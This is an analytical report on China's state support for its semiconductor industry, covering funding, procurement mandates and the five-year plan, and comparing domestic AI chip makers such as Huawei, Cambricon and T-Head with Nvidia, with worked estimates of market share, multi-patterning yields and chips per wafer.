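Adoption of domestic chipmaking tools beat its 2025 target, reaching 35 per cent. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) attributes the figure to the China Semiconductor Industry Association, an industry body with some interest in a flattering number. Chinese toolmakers started from very little. China Securities, a brokerage, put their share at 4.9 per cent in 2018 and 19.9 per cent in 2023. The controls gave Chinese factories a reason to change their tool suppliers, which may help explain why this was the target China beat.

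### The Big Fund, local money and tax relief

The national fund, usually called the Big Fund, mostly buys shares in companies. A foundry that needs money for a new plant can sell the fund a stake. The foundry pays no interest on that money, and if the plant loses money for years, the fund shares the loss. If the foundry later lists on a stock exchange, the fund can sell its shares and reinvest the proceeds. The fund's money comes from the Finance Ministry, state-owned banks and other state-owned companies, according to King & Spalding's *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry*.

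Global Trade Alert's *China*, a list of state measures, dates the three phases to October 2014, October 2019 and May 2024. The first raised about 139 billion yuan, the second about 204 billion and the third 344 billion ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. For comparison, the United States set aside $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies under the 2022 CHIPS Act.

The second phase opened five months after the Huawei listing, and the third came nineteen months after the rules of October 2022. The advisory committee had recommended both in 2015, so the controls can't be the reason these phases exist. The controls may well be part of the reason the third was so large, but new factories had also become more expensive, and a government pleased with its first two funds might have raised a bigger one anyway.

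The Big Fund's third phase is larger, but Triolo reports in American Affairs that it has been slow to pay out because officials became cautious after corruption scandals and the central government was reorganising its oversight. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's office became the centre of chip policy. It works with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and both back Huawei as the leader of much of the industry. The industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, supports a wider range of companies and worries that Huawei has too much influence.

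In late 2025 the NDRC got its own fund, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund. The plan is to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan for young companies in chips, AI and other technologies, and to wait fifteen to twenty years for a return, which officials call "patient capital". Smaller funds have followed. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese chip companies had formed one of 3.91 billion yuan. A month later, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) reported that the state-owned insurer China Life was about to set up another, worth $737 million.

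Provinces and cities also invest. The Shenzhen government, for example, owns SiCarrier. King & Spalding put the provincial funds at tens of billions of dollars already in the first years of the policy. Local governments also set their own targets. CSIS reports that in January 2026 Zhejiang province said it wanted home-grown chips and equipment at nodes from 7 down to 3 nanometres within five years.

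China gave chipmakers tax relief before it set up any of the funds. The 2014 policy built on State Council documents of 2000 and 2011 and extended income-tax benefits to firms that package and test chips or make materials and equipment. In July 2020, two months after BIS moved to stop foreign foundries from making Huawei's chips, the State Council went much further and exempted qualifying factories at 28 nanometres or finer from income tax for ten years. China cut import duties for chipmakers in March 2021. Income-tax exemptions help only profitable companies, whereas the Big Fund can keep a loss-making plant running.

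### How much money it comes to

NPR puts the support the Chinese state had already provided by December 2025 at more than $200 billion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, gives more than $150 billion for 2014 to 2030, which must include money that governments have announced but not yet spent. Both figures are minimums, so they are compatible. CSIS also gives $150 billion, but describes it as public money already channelled into the industry.

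As a rough check, the Big Fund's three phases raised about $100 billion at the exchange rates of the time, though much of the third phase was still unspent when Triolo wrote. Local funds add tens of billions more. Tax relief, cheap loans and land could easily bring the total to $150 billion or $200 billion, depending on what is included. The German broadcaster DW says the government has put in "hundreds of billions of dollars" since the American rules of 2022. That is hard to reconcile with either figure unless nearly all the money came in the last four years or DW's estimate includes money promised but not yet spent.

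None of these totals measures subsidies alone. When the Big Fund pays 10 billion yuan for shares, it gets an asset that may later be worth more or less than that, so the subsidy is only the part of the price that a private investor would have refused to pay. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, instead estimates what companies received. *OECD data show China-based semiconductor makers receive outsized industrial support* (Hsiao 2026) describes the OECD's new database, which covers 525 large manufacturing groups from 2005 to 2024. These estimates are better for comparing countries, but the database probably omits small and unlisted Chinese suppliers, which receive much of the newer money.

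### Telling companies what to buy

For years the state mainly made it cheaper to produce Chinese chips and tools. It now also tells companies to buy them, and many of these instructions are known only from press reports.

According to StratNews Global's *China Enforces 50% Local Equipment Rule for Chipmakers*, a chipmaker seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must use its procurement tenders to show that at least half of its equipment will be Chinese, and officials often reject proposals that fall short. No public document contains the rule. The account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, whose story Daily Sabah carried as *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) on 30 December 2025. Many other outlets repeated the story without adding confirmation, and the industry ministry did not comment.

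Officials treat 50 per cent as a minimum. "Eventually they are aiming for the plants to use 100% domestic equipment," one source said, in the version GDN Online published. Officials are strictest about plants that make older types of chips and make exceptions for advanced lines, for which China doesn't yet make some of the tools.

Lithography is the obvious gap in China's domestic chipmaking equipment. State-linked chipmakers placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools*.

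850,000,000 ÷ 421 ≈ 2 million yuan per order

That is less than $300,000 an order, and an immersion DUV machine from ASML costs tens of millions of dollars, so nearly all of the orders must have been for parts or much simpler machines.

The Reuters sources said the rule was leading chipmakers to choose Chinese suppliers even when they could still buy American, Japanese or European tools, so the export controls don't directly explain every order for Chinese tools.

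Reuters reported in November 2025 that data centres with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. This rule too is known only from people who spoke to reporters. The state was also pressing private companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

The Chinese state publishes only some of its procurement lists. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of "safe and reliable" central processors and operating systems for official use, all from Chinese suppliers. Two years later the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to an unpublished list for government bodies and state-owned companies. CSIS notes that the ministry also reportedly told telecoms operators in 2024 to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

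Local governments use electricity prices to make up for one weakness of Chinese chips. As MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* explains, domestic chips are less energy efficient, so data centres get energy subsidies for using them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces were cutting the bills of large data centres by up to half. It put the extra electricity for the same amount of work at 30 to 50 per cent compared with Nvidia's H20. Take 40 per cent as an example:

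1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

With the full discount, a data centre with Chinese chips would pay 30 per cent less for electricity than one with H20s paying the normal rate, even though it would use 40 per cent more. The local government or the power company pays for the discount, which does not ease the shortage of chips.

The controls do not fully explain this turn from paying producers to instructing buyers, some of which was under way before them. Companies in China interviewed for Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, described 2015 as a turning point after which discrimination against foreign suppliers grew in many high-tech sectors. A 50 per cent rule for tools would also have been impossible in 2018, when Chinese firms had about 5 per cent of the market, so officials may simply have waited until there were enough Chinese tools to buy.

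But the controls probably made officials less willing to let chipmakers refuse local tools, which they had mostly allowed until foreign tools became a risk too. The exceptions for advanced lines fit this reading, because officials still accept foreign tools there when the chip cannot be made without them.

### The plan for 2026 to 2030

The Communist Party's proposal for the current five-year plan calls for "extraordinary" measures across the whole chip supply chain. A more detailed plan for electronics manufacturing followed on 15 September 2026. Its first task for strengthening the industrial base is "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The chain runs from design software through materials and tools to packaging. The plan calls for better production on older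 nodes as well as progress on new ones, and it supports AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

The main numerical targets are for the electronics industry as a whole: revenue above 30 trillion yuan by 2030, with 3.5 per cent of revenue spent on research. Neither target specifies what share of the chips China uses should be Chinese. Thirteen chip executives have proposed a share of 80 per cent by 2030, according to All About Industries' *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs*, but this is not a state target.

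Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, described the goal as an industrial system "that cannot be easily crippled, has backups, and can lead in selected areas". In 2014, by contrast, officials hoped to reach the world's advanced level with foreign companies investing in China. A backup is worth having even if it is two generations behind, provided nobody abroad can shut it down. If Zhang reads the plan correctly, the state now puts independence ahead of catching up, a change that is hard to explain without the controls.

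On 3 November, the NDRC promised more fiscal and financial support without giving an amount, according to Xinhua's *China to beef up support for emerging pillar industries* (2026). The article also reports that China made 442.8 billion chips in the first nine months of 2026, 23.3 per cent more than a year earlier. That figure counts units, so a washing-machine chip counts the same as an Ascend AI chip.

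### Raising money on the stock market

Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, opened in 2019. Unlike China's older exchanges at the time, it could list companies that had never made a profit. That suits chip firms, which may spend heavily for years before they sell much. A listing raises money from the public and lets state funds and private investors that bought in early sell their shares.

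The government controls which companies can list on the stock market. For about two years no loss-making company could list, until regulators revived a special route in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *A New Gold Rush Begins in China's Hard Tech Sector* (2025). Regulators still require these companies to have advanced technology with commercial promise. Caixin Global's *The Competition Between A-Shares and H-Shares for Cutting-Edge Tech Firms* (2025) found that chip companies had the greatest need for capital and the longest queues to list. In 2026 regulators approved a share sale by the memory maker CXMT, which was seeking at least $4.4 billion. The columnist Hudson Lockett described a backlog of more than a thousand applicants, some of them waiting for the authorities to fast-track them.

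The investment bank Morgan Stanley examined 229 STAR listings from 2022 to 2026. The South China Morning Post reported the results, and TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* summarised them in September 2026. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on a "chokepoint", a product for which China depends on foreign suppliers, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. On a looser definition, the share of companies contributing to supply-chain self-sufficiency rose from 41 to about 60 per cent.

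The summary's figure of 21 chokepoint companies listing in 2026, 19 of them close to the chip supply chain, looks wrong. If 21 were a fifth of that year's listings, about 105 companies would have listed in 2026. Adding the more than 120 that listed in 2022 and the dozens that listed in 2023 would put the total well above the five-year figure of 229. Perhaps the 21 are the chokepoint companies from all five years, since 21 out of 229 is 9 per cent.

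TechRadar takes the trend as evidence that the controls helped China. The trend is what one would expect if founders and investors had sought gaps that the controls opened, but regulators' choices about who may list could also explain it. Regulators became much more selective between 2022 and 2026. If they turned away makers of consumer gadgets and approved toolmakers, the share of chokepoint companies would have doubled even if no additional ones had been founded. The analysis shows where the state wants the public's savings to go, but it is weaker evidence of how entrepreneurs responded to the controls.

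### Waste, and the case for paying for it

The drive has wasted a lot of money. Hongxin Semiconductor, a Wuhan company partly owned by a local government, planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on a plant for 14- and 7-nanometre chips. It ran out of money in 2020 and never produced chips commercially. In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of the Big Fund's president, the first of the scandals that later slowed the fund's third phase. In 2025 a court gave the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup a suspended death sentence for corruption. Unigroup, a chip group, had helped to found YMTC and had defaulted on its debts.

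Duplication is less dramatic and may have cost more. When Beijing names an industry as a priority, many local governments build the same thing. A Rhodium Group study describes "profound waste" from such projects across Chinese industry and lists older kinds of chips among the products with too much capacity. The chamber that published the study includes American companies that compete with Chinese ones, but the study also credits the policy with a remarkable rise in industrial ability.

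MERICS, a German research institute on China, described domestic AI chips as worse and less plentiful than Western ones. Its analyst Wendy Chang called the policy "a giant bet" because Chinese AI developers will bear the consequences if the domestic chips aren't good enough. A company that has to train a model on worse chips needs more time and engineering work, which totals of state support do not include.

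The defence of these policies is that toolmakers learn from the early losses. Suppose a factory installs a Chinese etching machine and its yield drops from 90 to 85 per cent for a year while the toolmaker's engineers fix the faults. The factory bears the loss, but every later customer gets the better machine. No factory will volunteer to go first, so a government that wants the machine has to pay or force one to do it. On this argument, a 50 per cent rule makes sense even if every plant that obeys it does worse for a while.

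Some evidence suggests the local sourcing rule works for etching. Reuters sources in *China Imposes 50% Local Sourcing Rule for Chipmakers* said Naura had recently put its etching tools into use at 14 nanometres and was testing them on SMIC's 7-nanometre line. One of them said the rule had forced Naura to improve quickly. That is one unnamed person's judgement, but it is consistent with what happened at YMTC.

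Rhodium's comparison of industries suggests that the defence is weakest for chipmaking tools. Chinese companies advanced most when a sector needed a lot of capital, had a large market (often with state support) or was too new to have an established leader. The state can supply capital and customers for chipmaking tools, but the field already has established leaders, so a Chinese toolmaker may learn a great deal every year and stay just as far behind them.

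The argument also applies to only some of the losses. Naura's engineers learn from a faulty machine on a working production line, but a province that builds another plant for ordinary chips, with machines and methods its neighbours already know, mostly adds to the surplus.

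## The AI chip designers: Huawei and its domestic rivals

A state-funded data centre that has to use Chinese AI chips can choose from many suppliers, of which the research firm IDC tracks eleven. Huawei, by far the largest, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, or 28 per cent of the total. Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3.

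Nvidia has its best chips made at TSMC, while the Chinese designers all depend on SMIC, according to MERICS. Huawei, Cambricon and the other Chinese designers therefore compete for SMIC's production capacity as well as for customers.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's current AI chips are the Ascend 950 family. The 950DT is the version with faster and larger memory, and Huawei can't make enough of them to meet demand. The company recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

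The next chip, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027. Wang Tao, Huawei's rotating chairman at the time, said so at the company's annual conference on 17 September, as 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* ("Huawei's Ascend 960 supernode arrives early"), reported. That is three quarters earlier than planned, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Huawei says the 960DT will perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice as many as the 950. On the BIS measure of computing power:

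2,000 × 8 = 16,000 TPP

Nvidia's H200 scores 15,800, as did the H100 in 2022. By Huawei's own figures and timetable, its best chip in 2027 will only match the computing power that Nvidia was selling more than four years earlier. Huawei plans to follow it with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026).

| Chip | Computing power (trillion 8-bit operations a second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power use |
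|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (maker's claim) | 144 GB (maker's claim) | 4 TB/s (maker's claim) | – |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT, due early 2027 | 2,000 (maker's claim) | 288 GB (maker's claim) | 9.6 TB/s (maker's 2025 plan) | – |
| T-Head Zhenwu V900, due early 2027 | – | 216 GB (maker's claim) | – | – |
| Nvidia H200 | about 1,980 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 to 5,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | up to 1,400 W |

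The B300 is the top chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and its successor, Rubin, will be faster. The 960DT compares much better on memory than on computing power. Its memory would help it run large models, because when a model responds to users, the chip often spends more time fetching data than calculating. The missing power figures matter because domestic chips use more electricity, which some provinces subsidise for that reason.

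Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by joining more of them together. Its SuperPoD, or supernode, connects chips with links so fast that they work almost like one machine. The version built on the Ascend 960 chip has more than 4,000 processors, according to Udinmwen's *Huawei’s newer systems can support models containing 10 trillion parameters* (2026). Huawei says customers already have more than 1,000 supernodes built on the older 910C chip, TechNode reported in *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

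Large clusters waste much of their computing power because chips have to wait for one another's results. Huawei says its newest links raise the share of computing power that does useful work in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20 to 35 per cent. Nvidia's clusters also lose time this way, but an AI company needs fewer of its B300 chips for the same work. Huawei uses more chips to make up for their lower performance, but those chips are also scarce, and Peddie describes the company as candid that supply can't keep up with demand.

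### Cambricon and the other independent designers

Beijing-based Cambricon builds its chips and software around its own instruction set, the basic commands a processor can carry out. It reportedly has deals with Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was 9.53 billion yuan, about double that of a year earlier, and its profit was 3.71 billion yuan, according to its unaudited third-quarter report (寒武纪, *2026年第三季度报告*, 2026). Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* puts third-quarter revenue at $530 million. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in China were more than four times that in the quarter to late October, even though Beijing was restricting imports.

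IDC's figures also allow a rough estimate of what Cambricon charges. Its 5 per cent share comes to about 100,000 chips in the first half of the year, when its revenue was 6 billion yuan:

6,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 60,000 yuan per chip

Cambricon's implied price is about $9,000 per card, less than the $11,400 that Chinese internet companies agreed to pay for Nvidia's workstation cards. This estimate is rough because IDC rounds its market shares and Cambricon may record a sale some time after IDC counts the shipment. Still, the price suggests that Cambricon competes more with Nvidia's weaker products than with the H200.

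At the end of September Cambricon had 11.7 billion yuan of inventory, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. It also owed its suppliers far more than at the start of the year. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) ("Domestic AI chip leader's profit up 147 per cent, inventory above 10 billion yuan") takes this as a sign that the company is securing large amounts of production capacity. That makes sense when SMIC doesn't have enough capacity to meet demand. But the balance of customers' advance payments fell from 188 million to 141 million yuan between June and September, so the inventory isn't proof of orders.

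Cambricon aims for at least 100 billion yuan in revenue from 2026 to 2028, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* ("Cambricon's nine-month revenue and profit both double"). If it takes in about 13.5 billion yuan in 2026, it will have to average more than 43 billion in each of the next two years. To do that, it will need SMIC to make several times as many of its chips, even if its designs improve.

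Hygon is larger by revenue, at 14.96 billion yuan for the nine months, 58 per cent more than a year earlier. But it also sells central processors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary servers, so its revenue is a poor measure of its AI business. MetaX, a younger maker of graphics processors, expected revenue of between 2.5 and 3.1 billion yuan for the same period, at least double the figure a year earlier. It also expected to turn a loss of 346 million yuan into a profit of at least 587 million. But nearly all of that profit came before July. 郑 calculates that MetaX's third-quarter result could have been anywhere between a loss of 25 million yuan and a profit of 105 million.

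Moore Threads, founded by a former head of Nvidia's China business, also makes graphics processors, as does Biren. Enflame sells mainly to Tencent, one of its shareholders. None of the three appears among the leading suppliers in the published IDC figures, so each probably had no more than about 3 per cent of the market.

BIS put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019, Cambricon in December 2022, and Moore Threads and Biren in October 2023. MetaX and Enflame were in none of those rounds. Moore Threads and Biren don't disclose which foundry makes their chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, but the listing shuts them out of TSMC's advanced production. Staying off the list now helps a designer less than it used to, because the January 2025 foundry rule applies regardless of who designed the chip.

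### T-Head and Kunlunxin

Alibaba's T-Head shipped about 140,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, more than any other Chinese designer except Huawei. In September Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said T-Head's next chip, the Zhenwu V900, was the most powerful AI chip in China, with three times the performance of the M890 launched in May. Mass production is due to begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026).

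Nobody outside Alibaba can check Wu's claim. Downing (2026) wrote in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* that even a theoretical figure for the chip's computing power "remains elusive". Huawei plans to have the 960DT ready in the same quarter, so the V900 may not be the most powerful Chinese chip when it goes on sale.

T-Head says its Zhenwu chips have more than 650 corporate customers, in fields such as finance, energy and self-driving cars. It also says M890 supernodes have run Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, models with more than 2 trillion parameters. 赵 (2026) reported both claims in *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* ("T-Head unveils the Zhenwu V900, on sale next spring"). Running models that large takes a lot of memory and fast links between chips, but it isn't evidence that anyone trained them on T-Head's hardware.

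Baidu's Kunlunxin, whose main chip has been the P800, shipped about 80,000 chips. The Pentagon's findings about Alibaba's and Baidu's military ties are separate from the Entity List.

A chip unit inside an internet company has a customer from the start. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, designs the chips and runs the cloud on which customers use both. If Qwen runs slowly on a Zhenwu chip, Alibaba's engineers can change the model, the software or the next chip, whichever is easiest, while Cambricon has to support whatever model a customer brings. This arrangement also makes it harder for Alibaba to sell chips to companies such as Tencent, which may not want to depend on a rival. Alibaba was still ordering Nvidia's workstation cards in bulk, so its own chips evidently don't cover its needs.

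### Custom chips and graphics processors

Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally developed to draw video game graphics and can handle many kinds of calculation. Several Chinese companies prefer application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), custom chips that do fewer things. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes the choice between GPUs and ASICs as the industry's central design debate.

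Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A custom chip can use more of its area for that and less for the circuits that make a GPU flexible, so it can do the same work with less electricity or on an older process node. This matters more in China than in the United States because SMIC can't offer designers the smaller transistors that TSMC can. An internet company designing its own chip also knows which models it will run, so it can leave out whatever they don't need. But researchers may invent an operation that the custom chip handles badly. GPUs from companies such as Moore Threads and MetaX can handle new operations more easily, and can be programmed in a similar way to Nvidia's.

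In the first half of 2026, shipments of AI chips other than GPUs rose by nearly 80 per cent to 1.016 million, while GPU shipments fell by 26 per cent to 991,000. GPUs made up less than half of shipments for the first time, according to 劉 (2026), *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* ("Nvidia's AI chip shipments to China fall 44 per cent").

It's tempting to conclude that Chinese buyers have gone off GPUs, but the same figures point to something else. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent, from about 1.21 million a year earlier. All GPU shipments together fell from about 1.34 million. Taking Nvidia away from both years leaves the other GPU makers:

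First half of 2025: 1,340,000 − 1,210,000 = 130,000

First half of 2026: 991,000 − 678,000 = 313,000

Other companies' GPU shipments therefore more than doubled, growing faster than custom chip shipments, though from a much smaller base. More than half of the custom chips were Huawei's. Many buyers probably wanted the best Chinese chip they could get, whichever type it was.

### How much of the market is Chinese

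Estimates of the Chinese share differ so much that the estimators must be measuring different things.

The research firm TrendForce looks at the market for AI servers. It gives Chinese chip suppliers 46 per cent for 2025, Chinese internet companies' own chips 20 per cent and foreign suppliers 34 per cent. For 2026 it forecasts 56, 23 and 21 per cent, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. IDC counts individual chips, and its growth rates imply that Nvidia had a much larger share in early 2025:

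Nvidia: 678,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.21 million

All chips: (991,000 ÷ 0.74) + (1,016,000 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 1.90 million

1.21 ÷ 1.90 ≈ 64 per cent

Nvidia would have had to sell almost nothing in the second half of 2025 for foreign suppliers' share to average only 34 per cent over the whole year. Chinese officials were discouraging purchases by then, but sales are unlikely to have fallen that far.

IDC's count for the first half supports TrendForce's projection of a 50 per cent domestic share in 2026, which is lower than TrendForce's June forecast. Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 47 per cent, and Nvidia had 34 per cent. The remaining 19 per cent belonged to the six smaller Chinese makers that IDC tracks and to foreign companies other than Nvidia. The six needed only 3 points of that to bring the Chinese total to half, and they very probably had more. Even if they had all 19 points,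 the Chinese total would be 66 per cent, so TrendForce's June figures, which add up to 79 per cent for Chinese companies, look too high.

Half of the chips may not provide half of the computing power. As 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) ("Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market falls to 34 per cent") points out, IDC doesn't say which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300. Few of Nvidia's chips can have been H200s, since hardly any of those had arrived by July. If the average Nvidia chip was twice as powerful as the average chip from other suppliers, Nvidia's 34 per cent of the chips provided just over half of the computing power. If Nvidia mostly shipped workstation cards, it provided less.

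China received about 2.01 million AI chips in the first half of 2026, only about 5 per cent more than a year earlier, although demand was clearly rising much faster. Chinese designers replaced the half a million chips that Nvidia no longer sold and added about 100,000 more. This supports the claim that the controls raised Chinese market share, but not the stronger claim about capability.

### Why software is the harder obstacle

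Huawei has CANN, and Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and T-Head each have their own software tools, so a Chinese company that leaves Nvidia has no single platform to move to. The chip shortage makes this problem worse, because buyers who can't get enough chips from one maker have to mix suppliers. An AI developer that has written 20 kernels of its own, for example, would have 20 to maintain with Nvidia. If it bought chips from five Chinese makers, it might have 100, and every change to the model could mean changing five versions.

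Huawei faces what Tom's Hardware calls a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because programmers write for widely used chips and buyers choose chips that already have software. Better chips alone won't solve this. Nvidia has had both the users and the software for years, while Huawei is still at an early stage by its own figures. At its September conference, Huawei announced that CANN had more than 5,000 monthly active developers, 61 per cent of them from outside the company. That makes roughly 3,000 outside developers, whereas Nvidia counts its developers in the millions, though by a looser measure. Wang Tao nevertheless said that Ascend had passed the turning point.

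Chinese chipmakers have tried to make switching easier. Huawei published CANN's source code in August 2025, so outside programmers can find and fix faults without waiting for Huawei. T-Head did the same with the software for its Zhenwu chips in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*). Huawei, Biren, Enflame, Moore Threads and others have also formed an alliance to agree on common model formats and definitions of operations. They hope developers will be able to write a program once in PyTorch and run it on any Chinese chip. Common definitions would help with standard operations, but much less with the kernels that leading AI companies write for themselves, because those are fast only when tailored to a particular chip.

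### DeepSeek on Ascend

DeepSeek has released the weights (learned parameters) of its V4-Pro model, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Many companies run such models with vLLM, an open-source program that handles requests from many users at once. According to Tao, vLLM Ascend, a version for Huawei's chips, now lists support for V4-Pro on several Ascend configurations.

Adapting a model of this kind starts with its number format. DeepSeek has published its large models in an 8-bit floating-point format since V3, and Huawei's older 910C has no circuits for that format. Engineers can convert the weights to 8-bit whole numbers, which may make the model less accurate, or store them as 16-bit numbers, which takes twice the memory. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits, which fits on eight 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. The 16-bit version needs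 sixteen. The Ascend 950 can use DeepSeek's 8-bit format directly, so some of the work of adapting a model to the 910C does not carry over to the newer chip.

Engineers then need Ascend kernels for the model's less common operations, such as the attention method it uses for long texts. They also have to divide the model among the chips. DeepSeek's models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips constantly exchange data, and a division that works well with Nvidia's links between chips may be slow with Huawei's. Finally, engineers compare the model's answers with those it produces on Nvidia's chips and look for whatever is slowing it down. A company that also wants to run V4-Pro on Cambricon's chips has to repeat most of this work.

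A model that vLLM Ascend supports can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but a company can't tell from that how many users each chip can serve, which determines what the service costs.

DeepSeek is planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, The Straits Times reported. That is equal to more than a quarter of the number of AI chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. By Huawei's figures, the chips would have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek plans to use the chips to run its models, not to train them.

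### Training models and running them

DeepSeek had already tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, reportedly after Chinese authorities persuaded it to. According to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware, the chips' performance was unstable, the links between them were too slow and Huawei's CANN software was too limited. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for running models.

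Training is harder to move than inference, partly because researchers keep changing the model. It also needs a second set of kernels to calculate how each parameter should change, and thousands of chips must stay synchronized. If a chip fails during training, the whole run may have to go back to its last saved state, whereas during inference another chip can take over the request.

By September 2026 the leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, were still training largely on Nvidia's chips and using more domestic chips to run the finished models. Li (2026) described the same division in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Huawei and T-Head say their 2027 chips are suitable for training the largest models, but no leading company has yet shown that it prefers them for this.

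Chinese chips have replaced many of Nvidia's for running models (inference), but very few for training the best ones. They have gained ground in inference partly because Nvidia's chips are scarce. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told Global Times that Ascend and Cambricon chips can already handle many inference tasks, and that companies that had counted on the H200 now have to consider them. The big internet companies also wanted their Nvidia workstation cards mainly for inference, so if Nvidia could deliver all of those cards and Beijing let them in, Chinese designers would probably lose some of the customers they have gained.

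## The factories, memory makers and toolmakers

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited advanced capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. SMIC also uses Dutch machines to print its advanced chips, so its current output is poor evidence of what China could make on its own.

### Printing one layer several times

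An immersion DUV machine shines 193-nanometre light through a thin layer of water. One exposure is enough to print the features of a 28-nanometre chip, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The lines on the finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip are so close together that a single exposure would blur them.

Multi-patterning gets around this. In the simplest version, the factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and prints every other line. It etches those lines into the material below, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps.

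Another version needs only one exposure. The factory prints a set of lines, deposits a thin film over them and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' sides. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. This doubles the number of lines, and repeating the process doubles it again. The method avoids aligning a second mask, but it takes several more rounds of deposition and etching. Chinese toolmakers are strongest in those two steps, so they can help SMIC partly make up for its weakness in lithography.

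A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) report on lithography dated April 2026. With DUV, about a dozen layers need two to four exposures each, which adds 12 to 36 exposures. AEI estimates that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

Extra exposures also lower the yield, because each new pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the last one. Suppose each extra exposure ruins 1 per cent of the chips:

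0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.70

SMIC would lose between 11 and 30 per cent of its chips to the extra exposures alone. If each extra exposure ruined 3 per cent of the chips, 36 of these exposures would leave only a third working. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print in one pass most of the layers that otherwise need several.

### How many processors a wafer yields

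A standard formula gives the approximate number of chips that fit on a wafer:

chips per wafer ≈ πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here r is the wafer's radius, d its diameter and A the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a large AI chip of 665 square millimetres:

70,686/665 − 942.5/36.5 ≈ 106 − 26 = 80

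If 40 per cent of the 80 chips on a wafer work, the factory gets 32 usable chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two chips in one processor, so those 32 are enough for 16 processors.

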